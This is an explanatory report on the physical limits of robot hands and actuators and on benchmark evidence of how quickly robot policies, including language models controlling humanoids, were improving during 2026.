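Counting sensors is a crude comparison, though. Some robot fingertips contain a small camera that films a soft surface from the inside as it deforms, which gives fine detail from a single sensor. Extra sensors may be redundant. Pei describes an experiment in which a Shadow hand kept 93% of its performance with 21 sensors instead of 92. But human skin has separate nerve endings for steady pressure, stretch and the tiny vibrations of a slipping object, so a pressure sensor detects only part of what a person feels.

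Wiring is one physical limit. In Columbia Engineering's *humans beat robots hands down*, the roboticist Matei Ciocarlie says engineers would struggle to wire thousands of sensors into a fingertip and get the information back out. With one wire each, 17,000 sensors would need 17,000 wires through the wrist. A grid of 131 rows and 131 columns would need 262 wires, but the electronics would have to read the sensors in turn, and signals can leak between neighbours. Data volume is less of a problem than it was. Reading all 17,000 sensors a thousand times a second, at two bytes each, produces 34 megabytes a second, which a modern computer can handle easily.

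Brooks describes a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden that shows how much touch helps with manual tasks. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she took four times as long, even though she could still see the match and feel forces in the rest of her hand. The demonstration involved only one person, who had no time to adapt to the numbness, but it separates the effect of touch from that of control unusually well, because her brain and muscles were the same both times.

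### Motors, heat and small joints

An electric motor produces torque from magnetic forces at the surface of its spinning part, the rotor. *Draft: A Parametric Tool for Robot Design Exploration* (2026) gives the torque as

τ = 2πσr²ℓ

where r is the rotor's radius, ℓ its length and σ the magnetic force on each unit of its surface. Stronger magnets or more current raise σ. But torque rises in proportion to current, while heat in the windings rises with its square, so doubling the torque produces four times the heat.

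Motors also become less efficient as they heat up. *Breaking speed scaling in quadrupedal robots via Huygens' coupled-pendulum dynamics* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that ran at over 10 metres per second for 86 seconds. As its motors warmed up, their magnets weakened and the resistance of their windings rose. A hot motor therefore needs more current for the same torque, which heats it further.

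Motors with smaller rotors usually have a lower σ because their thin windings carry less current. *Allometric Scaling Laws for Bipedal Robots* (Oke, Carter and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that torque rises with a motor's length to a power between 3 and 5. Halving every dimension cuts the weight to an eighth and the torque to between an eighth and a thirty-second, so torque per kilogram stays the same at best and falls to a quarter at worst. Among the commercial actuators in *A Parametric Tool for Robot Design Exploration*, weight rises with torque to the power 0.666. An actuator with a tenth of the torque therefore weighs about 22% as much and delivers less than half as much torque per kilogram.

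This makes fingers much harder to drive than arms. In *RAIPAL*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) built an 8.9 kg arm that moved a 20 kg load for a minute and a 5 kg load for 25 minutes. By their heat measurements, it can sustain nearly any load for longer than a person can. Its shoulder and elbow actuators weigh 1.5 kg each and deliver up to 120 newton-metres per kilogram, compared with 35 for the 0.36 kg forearm actuators. Different gearing explains part of that gap.

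The arm has no hand. Pressing with 20 N at the end of an 8 cm finger takes 1.6 newton-metres at the knuckle. One of the forearm actuators could easily supply that, but 20 of them would weigh over 7 kg, so makers of robot hands have to use much smaller motors or put the motors in the forearm and pull the fingers with tendons.

Heat already limits what complete robots can do. In *FALCON* (2025), a humanoid's wrist motors overheated when it carried more than 2 kg per arm, while the simulated robot, which had no heat limits, carried over 3 kg. *Autonomous Track Racing with a Commercially Available Humanoid* (2026) identifies motor heat as the main limit on sustained running speed. The team added metal plates to conduct the heat away, trained the policy to use less torque, and programmed the robot to slow down when its motor electronics passed 120 °C.

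Better designs can still get more out of ordinary motors, but a large gain in one part may bring only a small gain for the robot. In *Task-Oriented Co-Design and Optimization of Geared Actuators for Robotic Applications* (2026), software found an actuator with 68% more continuous torque per kilogram than a widely used commercial one, but the predicted jump height of a test leg rose by only 8%.

### Gears

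A reducer with a ratio of n multiplies the motor's torque by roughly n and divides its speed by n. It also multiplies the rotor's inertia at the joint, meaning its resistance to starting and stopping, by n². Going from the 7.33:1 gears in the forearm of Kim and colleagues' robot to the 22:1 gears in its upper arm triples the torque of a given motor but makes the rotor's inertia at the joint nine times as large. If the arm hits a table, that extra inertia makes the impact harder. Friction in the gears also masks small contact forces, so the robot can't detect them by measuring the motor's current.

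Tightening gears reduces slack but increases friction. Kim and colleagues ran their new gears under load and found that friction fell as slack increased. They chose the tightness by experiment. Precision reducers are also hard to buy in large numbers, which matters more for mass production than for a prototype.

### Batteries

A battery's chemistry sets how much energy each kilogram can store, and the robot has to carry those kilograms. Suppose a humanoid weighs 60 kg without its battery and uses 8 watts for each kilogram of total weight, and that the battery stores 200 watt-hours per kilogram, a reasonable value for a lithium-ion pack. With m kilograms of battery, it runs for

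200m / (8 × (60 + m)) hours

A 10 kg battery stores 2 kilowatt-hours and lasts 3.6 hours. Doubling it to 20 kg extends that to only 6.3 hours, because the robot uses part of the added energy to carry the added weight. An eight-hour shift would need a battery of about 28 kg. A factory can avoid much of this problem by swapping or recharging batteries, but that doesn't increase the peak power a battery can supply. ANYmal, the four-legged robot described earlier, fell short of its simulated speed because its battery couldn't supply enough current.

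### The alternatives that ARIA funds

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has a programme that funds new kinds of robot hardware. According to ARIA's *Robot Dexterity*, the programme began in 2024, has funded 26 teams and now has £94 million, up from £57 million. techUK's *Robot Actuators* (2025) describes the actuator projects, most of which aim for designs that need no gears or that work well at the size of a finger.

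| Project | How it produces movement | What the team still had to solve in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sangtera | Surface tension in liquid, switched by electrodes | Fitting it into a finger joint |
| Artimus Robotics | Electric forces pump liquid around a soft pouch | Better materials for human-sized robots |
| Pliantics | Voltage squeezes a stretchy membrane | High voltage, reliability, manufacture |
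| Elysium Robotics | Voltage stretches bundles of tiny fibres | Building full-size muscles |
| Wavedrives | Magnets transmit force without touching | Shrinking it without losing efficiency |

Sangtera says its actuators have hundreds of times the torque density of traditional ones. If such an actuator also lasted for millions of movements, it could eliminate the finger problem. Most of the actuators in the table are electrostatic, so they don't need the thick windings that make small motors inefficient.

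Other teams work on touch, including one at the University of Cambridge that uses electrical impedance tomography. This method locates pressure on a continuous conducting skin from changes in voltage, so the skin doesn't need a wire for every point. ARIA also funds simulators and automated design.

In *Robotic Dexterity*, the founding document of ARIA's programme, Read (2024) aimed to transform robotic manipulation within five years. ARIA is now looking for a partner to help turn the programme's components into complete systems for use in the field. Even a successful component therefore needs a second round of development inside a working robot.

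### Which questions need a physical test

AI helps most with questions that a computer can answer.

| Source of the answer | Example | Typical time | What AI can save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | How much force does a shoulder need? | Minutes | Nearly all the work |
| Simulation | Where should the thumb sit? | Minutes to days | Most of the work, if the simulator is accurate |
| Short bench test | How hot does a wrist get holding 3 kg? | Minutes to days, once the part exists | Unnecessary tests |
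| Wear test | How many grasps can a tendon survive? | Weeks to months | Weak candidates, before the test starts |

Kim and colleagues calculated their strength targets. An above-average man's shoulder can produce 115 newton-metres, of which 13 hold up his own outstretched arm. Dividing the rest by a reach of 0.79 metres gives 129 newtons at the hand. They then needed a bench test to measure how quickly each joint loses heat, because that depends on the metal around the motor. A similar test, with a weight in the robot's hand, would have revealed the weak wrists in *FALCON* within minutes.

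Wear tests are hard to shorten. A robot hand that grasps once every three seconds needs five weeks of continuous running to reach a million grasps. Testing ten hands at once shows how much their lifetimes vary, but each still needs five weeks. Moving the hands faster heats the motors and may cause failures that normal use wouldn't. Battery tests take longer, since a thousand five-hour charge and discharge cycles take about seven months. AI could learn to predict wear from early signs, such as rising friction, but it would first need records from many parts that had run until they failed.

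Repairs and waiting for parts also slow development. SoTA Letters' *Accelerating Robotics at Software Speed*, by the founders of a company that sells robot testing, gives the example of a replacement motor that takes two weeks to arrive. It also points out that a robot has hundreds of moving parts and works only when all of them do. If 300 parts each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, the robot works 74% of the time.

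### Is hardware or software the main constraint?

An essay in Inference Magazine argues that very capable AI would not quickly produce robots able to do all human work. Even with a perfect simulator and the best possible training method, today's robot hands would lack the strength and touch for many jobs. Better hands need new materials. AI can propose these but still needs experiments to find out how they behave. A touch sensor might look excellent in simulation but fail after a month of intense use. According to the essay, AI should reduce the number of prototypes but not eliminate them.

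Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in a comment on Inference Magazine's essay that a superintelligent AI could do a great deal of physical work with existing robots. He said that people learn to operate an unfamiliar teleoperated robot in hours, and that such robots can already do much more than autonomous ones. In his view, an AI that deserved to be called superintelligent would operate them at least as well as people do.

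Read had already questioned this kind of reasoning. Engineers tend to conclude that a robot's hardware is good enough if a person can do the task by teleoperating it. But the human brain is very good at working around poor hardware, so the demonstration may hide how much control the task needs. This is a good reason not to expect today's policies to match a teleoperator, but a weaker objection to Byrnes, who assumes an AI at least as capable as the human brain. For such an AI, Read's point is that better hardware might do the same job with much less computing.

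### What teleoperated robots can and cannot do

If a person can complete a task by operating a robot remotely, the robot's hardware is capable of that task. A failed attempt is weaker evidence that the hardware is inadequate, because the headset, the controls or the delay between command and movement may be at fault.

Robots have succeeded at quite a lot of light work. De La Cruz (2026), in *Present-Day Developments*, describes a San Francisco woman who hired a humanoid cleaner from Tau Robotics for $30 an hour and thought it did a solid job, although a person was controlling it remotely. In *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (2026), people operating two robot arms with software that helped them avoid failures folded a towel in 39 of 40 attempts and poured water in all 40.

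They were slow, however, taking 157 seconds to fold the towel and 78 seconds to pour the water. Part of that delay comes from the controls. With a virtual-reality interface and no such assistance, folding took 234 seconds. *PUPPET* (2026) found a similar effect with 30 participants, who finished a task in 69 seconds using virtual reality and 95 seconds using a flat screen.

Remote control slows delicate work more. In *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (2026), people moved an eye-surgery instrument by hand and through a remote controller. By the fourth attempt, the median time was 37 seconds by hand and 111 seconds remotely. The gap was still shrinking with practice, so an AI that could practise for thousands of hours might close much of it.

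Tasks that depend on contact provide the best evidence for Inference Magazine's side. In one study that Pei describes, operators who controlled a robot hand through camera tracking, with no force feedback, never managed to wipe a whiteboard or type. In another, adding data from fingertip touch sensors raised the success of trained policies by 25% on average. *In good hands*, an article by roboticists, says that some tasks, such as stopping a knife just before it cuts into the table, need a response within milliseconds. A remote operator can't react that fast, but software on the robot might if the sensors and motors are quick enough.

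Recent AI results support Byrnes on easier tasks. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-6 Astra to direct a commercial Unitree humanoid through a library of ready-made skills. The robot tidied a kitchen it had never seen, without further training, so its hardware was good enough for that job before the software was.

Such robots may not be as cheap as claimed, because their hands wear out. If a $16,000 Wuji hand lasts for its rated 300,000 cycles, each grasp costs about five cents. A warehouse robot that made 10,000 grasps a day would cost over $500 a day in hand wear, more than many warehouse workers earn. A household robot that made 500 grasps a day would cost about $27. With a $6,500 hand that lasted a million cycles, the warehouse robot's daily cost would fall to $65. Simpler grippers are already cheaper, but they can't do everything a hand can.

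Byrnes is probably right that software is now the main constraint on light and fairly slow work. Work that needs sustained force, fine touch or thousands of grasps a day will also require better hardware. Inference Magazine's argument is therefore strongest against forecasts that AI will soon automate all physical work, and weak against forecasts that it will soon automate a lot of it.

### How much time faster design would save

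If AI speeds up a share f of each development cycle by a factor s, the whole cycle becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

In an invented example, a company needs six cycles of 12 weeks, or 72 weeks in all, to develop a robot. It spends half of each cycle on design and simulation and half on building and testing. AI makes design and simulation ten times faster, cutting them from 6 weeks to 0.6. Each cycle then takes 6.6 weeks, which is 1.8 times faster, and six cycles take about 40 weeks. If better designs also reduce the number of cycles to three, the total falls to about 20 weeks.

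| Assumptions | Weeks per cycle | Cycles | Total weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 12 | 6 | 72 |
| Half the work ten times faster | 6.6 | 6 | 39.6 |
| The same, with fewer cycles | 6.6 | 3 | 19.8 |
| Design takes no time at all | 6.0 | 3 | 18.0 |
| Design only three times faster | 8.0 | 3 | 24.0 |
| Design is a quarter of the work | 9.3 | 3 | 27.9 |
| Design is 80% of the work | 3.4 | 3 | 10.1 |

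Development time depends most on the number of cycles, closely followed by the time spent on physical work. Starting from the 20-week case, cutting the number of cycles by 10% would save 10% of the time, and cutting the physical work by 10% would save 9%. Making AI 10% faster at design would save less than 1%. Once design is ten times faster, making it instantaneous would save less than two more weeks in total, about as much as avoiding one late motor delivery.

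The assumption of three cycles is also the least certain. RoboBuilder partly supports it, because none of its early designs worked when built, while 66% did after bench tests had corrected the simulator. But RoboBuilder did not need to test whether its brick robots would survive a year of use. If the company in the illustration had to add a five-week wear test to every cycle, three cycles would take 35 weeks instead of 20. Testing only the final version would bring the total to 25 weeks.

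Robots might eventually shorten the physical half of development as well. SoTA Letters argues that robotics lacks the feedback loop of AI research because a better robot doesn't help to build the next one, and that is mostly true today. But ENPIRE's arms already ran their own experiments, and a capable robot could swap parts and run bench tests overnight. This would save labour and waiting time, though a million grasps would still take five weeks.

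### How often makers release new generations

Release dates give a rough idea of how quickly companies now develop robot hands. According to Pei, the Wuji and Sharpa hands each had a first version in 2025 and a second in 2026. Inspire, another Chinese maker, had a longer gap between versions but made a bigger change. Its standard hand, from 2023, has six driven joints, and its new hand, from 2026, has 24, including two in the wrist. These gaps are not development times, because a company can start on the next version before it releases the current one.

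None of the three makers appears to have published how much time AI saved between versions. The measured gains are for individual stages, such as the nine minutes AID-SR took to design a simulated robot. SoTA Letters cites Anthropic's report that the company's typical engineer was merging about eight times as much code per day in mid-2026 as in 2024. If software development were a quarter of the work on a new hand and became eight times faster, the whole cycle would speed up by only 28%. To measure the saving, a maker would have to record the weeks spent on design, waiting, building and testing for two similarly difficult products, one developed with AI and one without.

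## Measuring how fast robots are improving

Release dates show how often companies replace a robot, but not how much better the new one works. Measuring improvement requires repeating the same test over time, and few companies publish results from such tests. Most announcements include a single success rate and a video, both of which can be misleading.

### How to read a claim

A robot's success rate depends on what counts as a success. For example, the robot may earn credit for each towel or only for the whole pile, and it may get one try or eight. Many companies also speed up their videos, which hides the robots' real speed. Rivière and Denain found that robots usually take 3 to 10 times as long as a person. A slow robot can still be useful. One that works at a quarter of a person's speed for 20 hours a day does as much as a person does in five hours.

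Robots that work long shifts may still rely on human help. Loki Robotics says its cleaning robots worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for over six months, but remote operators had to step in for many unusual situations. Without a count of interventions per hour, nobody can tell how much labour such a robot saves.

A robot that works in one place may fail in another. Physical Intelligence's robot used a key to open a lockbox and a door, but it turned the key to the right angle without looking at the keyhole, so it had probably trained on those particular locks. Rivière and Denain advise readers not to assume that a robot's skill carries over to new settings unless a test shows that it does.

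A long uncut recording is better evidence than an edited clip, which can leave out every failure. Figure filmed a humanoid robot sorting parcels for an hour without a cut. By the company's count, the robot was about 95% accurate, and it recovered from its mistakes, though it worked at about a quarter of a person's speed.

Who ran the test also matters, because developers who test their own robots choose the tasks, the objects and when to stop counting. Most of the results below come from the companies that make the robots or the models.

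### What 99% means over a long task, and how to prove it

Suppose a chore has 20 steps and the robot completes each one 99% of the time. If failures are independent, the chance of completing all of them is

0.99^20 ≈ 0.82

so the robot fails almost one chore in five. To finish the whole chore 99% of the time, it would need to succeed at each step 99.95% of the time.

Retrying is an easier way to make a chore more reliable when its steps can be repeated. If the robot detects every failed step and retries it once, and the retry also works 99% of the time, each step fails once in 10,000 times and the whole chore succeeds 99.8% of the time.

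Proving high reliability takes many trials. If a robot's true failure rate is 1%, the chance that it gets through n trials without failing is 0.99^n. To rule out a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, that chance has to be no more than 5%:

0.99^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298

Showing that a robot fails less than 1% of the time takes about 300 trials without a failure, or about 475 if one trial fails. Showing a failure rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. At five minutes per trial, including the reset, 300 trials take 25 hours and 3,000 take 250 hours.

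The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the robot's future work, so three hundred successes on one table in one laboratory are weak evidence of how the robot will perform on other tables.

### Where robots stood in February 2026

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain of Epoch AI rated 14 tasks on a five-level readiness scale. They based each task's rating on the robot that did it best, whether a humanoid, an arm or a drone.

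| Level | What it means | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Robots have done only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in the lab | Robots have individual skills, with severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects such as keys, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
| Validated in the lab | Most of the skills work fairly reliably in controlled conditions | Sorting packages, folding basic laundry, tidying a bedroom |
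| Pilot deployment | Robots do real work in a limited area or role | Carrying a person through a building, delivering food |
| Production deployment | Robots do the work commercially and are worth the money | Warehouse picking, underwater navigation |

Navigation led because small errors matter less. A robot can be 10 cm off when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass. Navigation also rarely involves managing contact forces, so navigation policies trained in simulation work better on real robots than policies for tasks that do. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds that most robots struggle in unstructured places and describes autonomous vehicles as the notable exception.

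Warehouse picking involves contact, but companies can arrange the workplace around the robot. Amazon's Vulcan arm works in an area without people, moves items between storage compartments at close to human speed, and calls for help with the few it can't handle. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such systems are over 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%.

Assembly and cooking are hard for robots because both require tools, varied parts or ingredients, and long sequences of steps. The robot that came closest to assembling IKEA furniture positioned one type of plank while a person did all the screwing. Cooking also requires correct timing, because a robot can't undo overcooking. Epoch AI's version of the cooking task also required the robot to learn new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations, which no robot had attempted.

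A task could receive a low rating even if robots had some of the skills it required. The battery maker CATL says its humanoids plug flexible cables into battery packs with 99% reliability at human speed. Epoch AI still rated plugging in PC cables at the second-lowest level, because nobody had shown a robot doing it in the cramped space of a PC case.

### Reliable on towels, or able to work in a new home

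The best evidence of sustained work came from a DYNA Robotics robot that folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours, with a 99.4% success rate and no human intervention. It failed about five times, so its true failure rate on those napkins was probably between 0.2% and 1.4%.

DYNA put the robot's speed at about 60% of a person's. At 850 napkins a day, the robot took about 100 seconds for each, which implies that a person needs about a minute. A minute is plausible for an elaborate restaurant fold but slow for a simple one.

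DYNA's commercial results are more convincing. In three months, its robot folded over 200,000 towels for ten business clients, and 99% passed the quality check. Up to 2,000 towels needed refolding, which a laundry can easily handle. However, the work was uniform, with none of the mixed clothing in household laundry.

Physical Intelligence had better evidence that robots' skills transfer to new places. It trained its π0.5 model on data from around 104 homes, then tested it on tidying bedrooms in homes that weren't in the training data. The model did nearly as well as one trained in the test homes, but it often failed on the first try. A later model, π0.6, was tested on folding 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. The company reports 95% success on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans. The harder items took at least ten times as long as a person would need.

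In February, one company's robot was reliable on uniform items, while another company's robots could cope with unfamiliar homes but made more mistakes. A household robot needs both abilities. Figure's Helix 2.5 was still far from combining them when it later completed 56% of its chores in 30 unfamiliar homes.

### Factory work since February

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's newest robot foundation model on 10 November. Google tested it on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apollo 2, a humanoid made by the American company Apptronik, took metal brackets from bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), the robot succeeded 96% of the time, but Google did not disclose the number of trials, their length or the pace of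 the line.

Those omissions make the figure hard to interpret. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 trials, its true success rate could be anywhere from 80% to nearly 100%, whereas 960 successes in 1,000 trials would narrow the range to about 95% to 97%. The unit also matters, because if 96% is the rate for a single part and a container holds ten parts, the robot fills only 66% of containers without a mistake.

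This robot falls short of Epoch AI's standard for warehouse picking, which was over 99%. At one part a minute, a 4% failure rate would mean a mistake every 25 minutes, and someone would have to stay nearby. The trial still marks progress, because robots had sorted packages, a similar task, only in the lab by February, and sorting car parts would now count as a pilot deployment on Epoch AI's scale. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, says the model needed only a few weeks of extra training and that its performance fell very little when it moved to the real line.

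BMW is running a similar trial in South Carolina, where Figure's humanoids move components from containers into trolleys. Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*, from August, quotes BMW's Ulrich Wieland saying "they're still slower than humans". It also quotes Ben Armstrong of MIT, who thinks simpler machines could do many of these repetitive jobs much more cheaply. If he is right, a humanoid might not be worth buying even if it matched a human worker.

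### Household and dexterous work since February

Google DeepMind tested Gemini Robotics 2.5 on more than 200 tasks and compared it with an earlier model. 智东西 lists some of the results:

| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Picking up pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table | 29% | 75% |
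| Untying a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hanging up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
| Folding trousers | 0% | 40% |

These are probably among the tasks that improved most. For whole categories of task, success rates rose by 30% to 100% in relative terms, so a category that started at 40% would have ended between 52% and 80%. The new model was also 20% to 30% faster, so a robot that used to take five times as long as a person would now take about four times as long.

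The previous generation had already filled one gap in Epoch AI's list. As of February, no robot had closed a trash bag. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced Gemini Robotics 2 on 30 July. The model tied a trash bag in 44% of attempts, according to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. Epoch AI's full task also includes pulling the bag out of its bin and carrying it outside.

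The same model unscrewed a light bulb 92% of the time but screwed one in only 36% of the time. Screwing it in means lining up the threads first, a small, precise movement of the kind Epoch AI had found unreliable. The model picked objects up from a table 68% of the time and from the floor 46% of the time.

HomeBody's humanoid tidied an unfamiliar kitchen by gathering coffee bags and throwing away old cartons. Epoch AI's kitchen task is harder because it includes loading a dishwasher and wiping surfaces.

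Robots do much worse on average across many chores than in these selected results. Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, reported in April that Stanford's AI Index put robots' failure rate on household tasks at roughly 88%. That figure and Physical Intelligence's 95% success rate at folding T-shirts can both be right, because folding a T-shirt is among the easier household tasks for a robot.

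### Language models at the controls

Rivière and Denain expected general language models to help mainly with planning. Within months, some of those models were controlling robots directly.

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested nine language models in November on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. The firm's *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) explains that each model had five practice episodes per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. The firm then tested each model on ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and details.

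OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43, and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. With partial credit, they scored 71.0, 57.5 and 53.7. Success varied widely between tasks. Astra succeeded in all 40 episodes of four tasks: playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus, fitting a part onto a moving cart, and walking to a goal, which every model did every time. It succeeded in 21 of its other 60 episodes.

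The hardest tasks were loading the dishwasher and the washing machine. In 90 attempts, the models put a total of five dishes in the dishwasher rack, and no robot ended an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine. Even the perfect scores are based on only ten episodes each, too few to show high reliability.

A second test that month, Robots' Last Exam, produced much lower scores. It uses ten scenes from real jobs, such as making milk tea, making coffee and working a till. 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 both scored zero on manipulation. Astra's skill was the same in both tests, so the gap between 61 and zero comes from the choice of tasks and the scoring.

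RoboColiseum, a simulated test, helps show where models are weak. In October, four language models beat specialised robot policies at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to a specialised policy called Paimon at opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a model that recognised a pot but gripped it awkwardly. Once instructed to hold the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands.

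*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) found that GPT-6 Astra, controlling a real two-armed robot, passed a difficult object-selection test 90% of the time, compared with 30% for conventional control software. When Astra could only choose from a list of ready-made movements described in words, it passed an easier test 25% of the time. Toropov works for Toloka, which sells data and evaluations to AI companies.

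Controlling a robot this way is slow and expensive. Each of Toropov's episodes cost about $5. *Robot-Use Agents* attributes the delay between commands to model thinking time and internet speed. A language model can instead supervise a faster trained policy and reject movements that look likely to fail. In tests by Anthropic, the policy lost most of its usefulness when earlier language models supervised it. The best current models preserve most of that usefulness and improve results on tasks that the policy can't do alone.

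### Leaderboards with repeated entries

A leaderboard that tests each new policy the same way should show the trend more clearly than company announcements do. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, an essay from mid-2026, compared three leaderboards and found no clear winner.

In RoboArena, volunteers run two policies on real robot arms, using a task of their choice, and judge which did better. Some volunteer teams did not complete all their assigned comparisons, which could have skewed the ranking. The site now marks entries with few results. In June, Feng (2026) reported in *China just beat Nvidia on a global robotics ranking* that one of these entries was from Spirit AI, a Chinese start-up that had just taken first place.

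Nvidia's staff run every test on RoboLab-120, a simulated benchmark. This prevents outsiders from manipulating the results, but few policies get tested, and Nvidia's own was in first place. MolmoSpaces, another simulated benchmark, covers a wider range of tasks. Systems that combine AI models with conventional planning do well on it.

The older π0.5 still ranked near the top on some of these lists. According to the essay, this is partly because its training data included tens of thousands of hours of high-quality recordings from real robots. An older model's high rank could mean that progress is slow, or that the test is too easy to separate the newer models.

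Cost keeps most leaderboards small or simulated. In one contest at Meta, about 60 teams entered in simulation, but the organisers tested only three on a real robot. RoboColosseum, which is separate from RoboColiseum, aims to share that cost. According to *Real robot evaluations need open failure logs* (O'Shei, 2026), it will offer 10,000 hours on more than 100 real robots and publish every attempt, including failures. At five minutes per trial, 10,000 hours is enough for 120,000 trials, or 400 runs of the 300-trial test.

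### How steep is the trend?

The best available slope comes from the Robot Intelligence Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one rating for each policy. The ratings work like those in chess. If one policy's rating is d points above another's, the odds that it will get the higher score on the same benchmark are

odds = 10^(d/400)

A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and each additional 120 points or so doubles the odds. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) compares the best policy at each date with π0, the leader in October 2024. By 17 November 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the best policy's odds against π0 had reached about 100 to 1.

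| Period | Change in the leader's odds against π0 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 to November 2026 | from even to about 100 to 1 | 5 months (fitted trend) |
| August 2025 to August 2026 | 2.4 times | 9.5 months |
| Three months to November 2026 | over 9 times | 5 weeks (fitted since September) |

The recent acceleration is real, but it depends heavily on two models. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra together added 281 points in eight days, which multiplies the odds by five. Over the rest of the three months, the odds grew by a factor of only about 1.8, a doubling time of just over three months. Playground also found that specialised robot policies were still on the slower, five-month trend.

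Playground thinks the jump came from AI companies training their models specifically to use robots. Across 21 language models, coding skill and robot skill usually rise together, with a rank correlation of 0.81. But GPT-6.2 Astra's robot skill rating is 382 points higher than its coding scores predict. Google's newest Gemini 4 model improved a lot at coding but only slightly at controlling robots. If Playground is right, the jump could be a one-off gain from a neglected kind of training or the start of a faster trend as other companies do the same, and three months of data is too little to tell which.

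A simpler measure is the share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80% of the time. On five benchmarks that Playground has tracked since January 2025, this share also rose, from 17% to 25% in a year and then to 43% in the next three months. On precision tasks, the odds of success didn't measurably improve for a year and then rose 21-fold.

A robot's odds of outscoring a rival can rise faster than its usefulness. On the real robots of a benchmark called RoboDojo-RC, the best language model fully finishes one in ten of the hardest tasks. Playground projects that this would rise to about one in four after another year in which the odds of outscoring a rival double every five months. The leader's odds of outscoring a rival on the index would grow more than fivefold over that year, while its odds of finishing a task would grow only threefold.

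At the faster pace, the model would finish about nine in ten tasks, and the cost of each completed task would fall from $115 to about $12, even if computing got no cheaper. Each completed task takes an average of ten attempts, at about $11.50 each, when one in ten succeeds, but little more than one attempt when nine in ten do. The time per completed task would fall for the same reason, from 30 minutes to about three.

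Playground sells evaluations of robot policies, so it benefits from interest in the subject. Its raw ratings still deserve more weight than its projections, because they put many companies' policies on one scale.

### Why most results do not form a trend

A chart that combined results from different folding tests could wrongly suggest that robots are getting worse. DYNA's robot scored 99.4% on napkins, Physical Intelligence's scored 95% on T-shirts and shorts, and Helix 2.5 scored only 62% on towels. But Helix 2.5 had to fold four towels in a row, in homes it had never seen, and got no credit for folding only three.

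Even one company's results can be hard to compare over time. Gemini Robotics 2 scored 32% on a dustpan task in July. In November, the earlier model in Google's comparison scored 0% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. The task, the robot or the model must have been different, so we can't calculate a rate of improvement from July to November.

*How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* points out that motor type, sensor placement, backlash and heat often affect a result more than the policy does. When a company changes the hand and the model together, readers can't tell from the new score which change helped. Developers can also choose from dozens of simulated benchmarks and report the ones that suit their method.

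Success rates given as percentages also distort the pace of improvement. A rise from 50% to 59% and one from 90% to 99% are both nine points, but the first removes less than a fifth of the failures and the second removes nine-tenths. Failure rates or odds show the pace more fairly.

For language models, the research group METR uses a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes half the time. A robot version is easy to calculate when all steps are equally hard. If each step succeeds with probability p, the robot has an even chance of completing

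ln 0.5 / ln p

steps in a row. That is 69 steps at 99% and 693 at 99.9%, so cutting the failure rate to a tenth makes the horizon ten times as long.

Real physical tasks don't fit this model well, because their difficulty depends more on precision, contact and variety than on length. DYNA's robot folded napkins for 24 hours without help, while Gemini Robotics 2 usually failed to screw in a light bulb, which takes a person seconds. A single time horizon for robots would depend mostly on which tasks the tester picked. Robocurve, a start-up that wants to do for robots what METR does for language models, is instead building separate benchmarks for different industries.

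### Forecasts that have come due

Early in 2026, Rintamaki's *The One Nine Thesis* predicted that by the end of the year robots would be able to handle objects at human speed, with at least 90% general-purpose reliability in the real world. With less than a month left, that has not happened. Helix 2.5 completed 56% of its trials on three chores it had trained for, and GPT-6.2 Astra finishes one in ten of the hardest RoboDojo-RC tasks. Some robots do meet both the speed and reliability standards on narrow jobs, as Vulcan does in warehouses, but the forecast was for general-purpose work.

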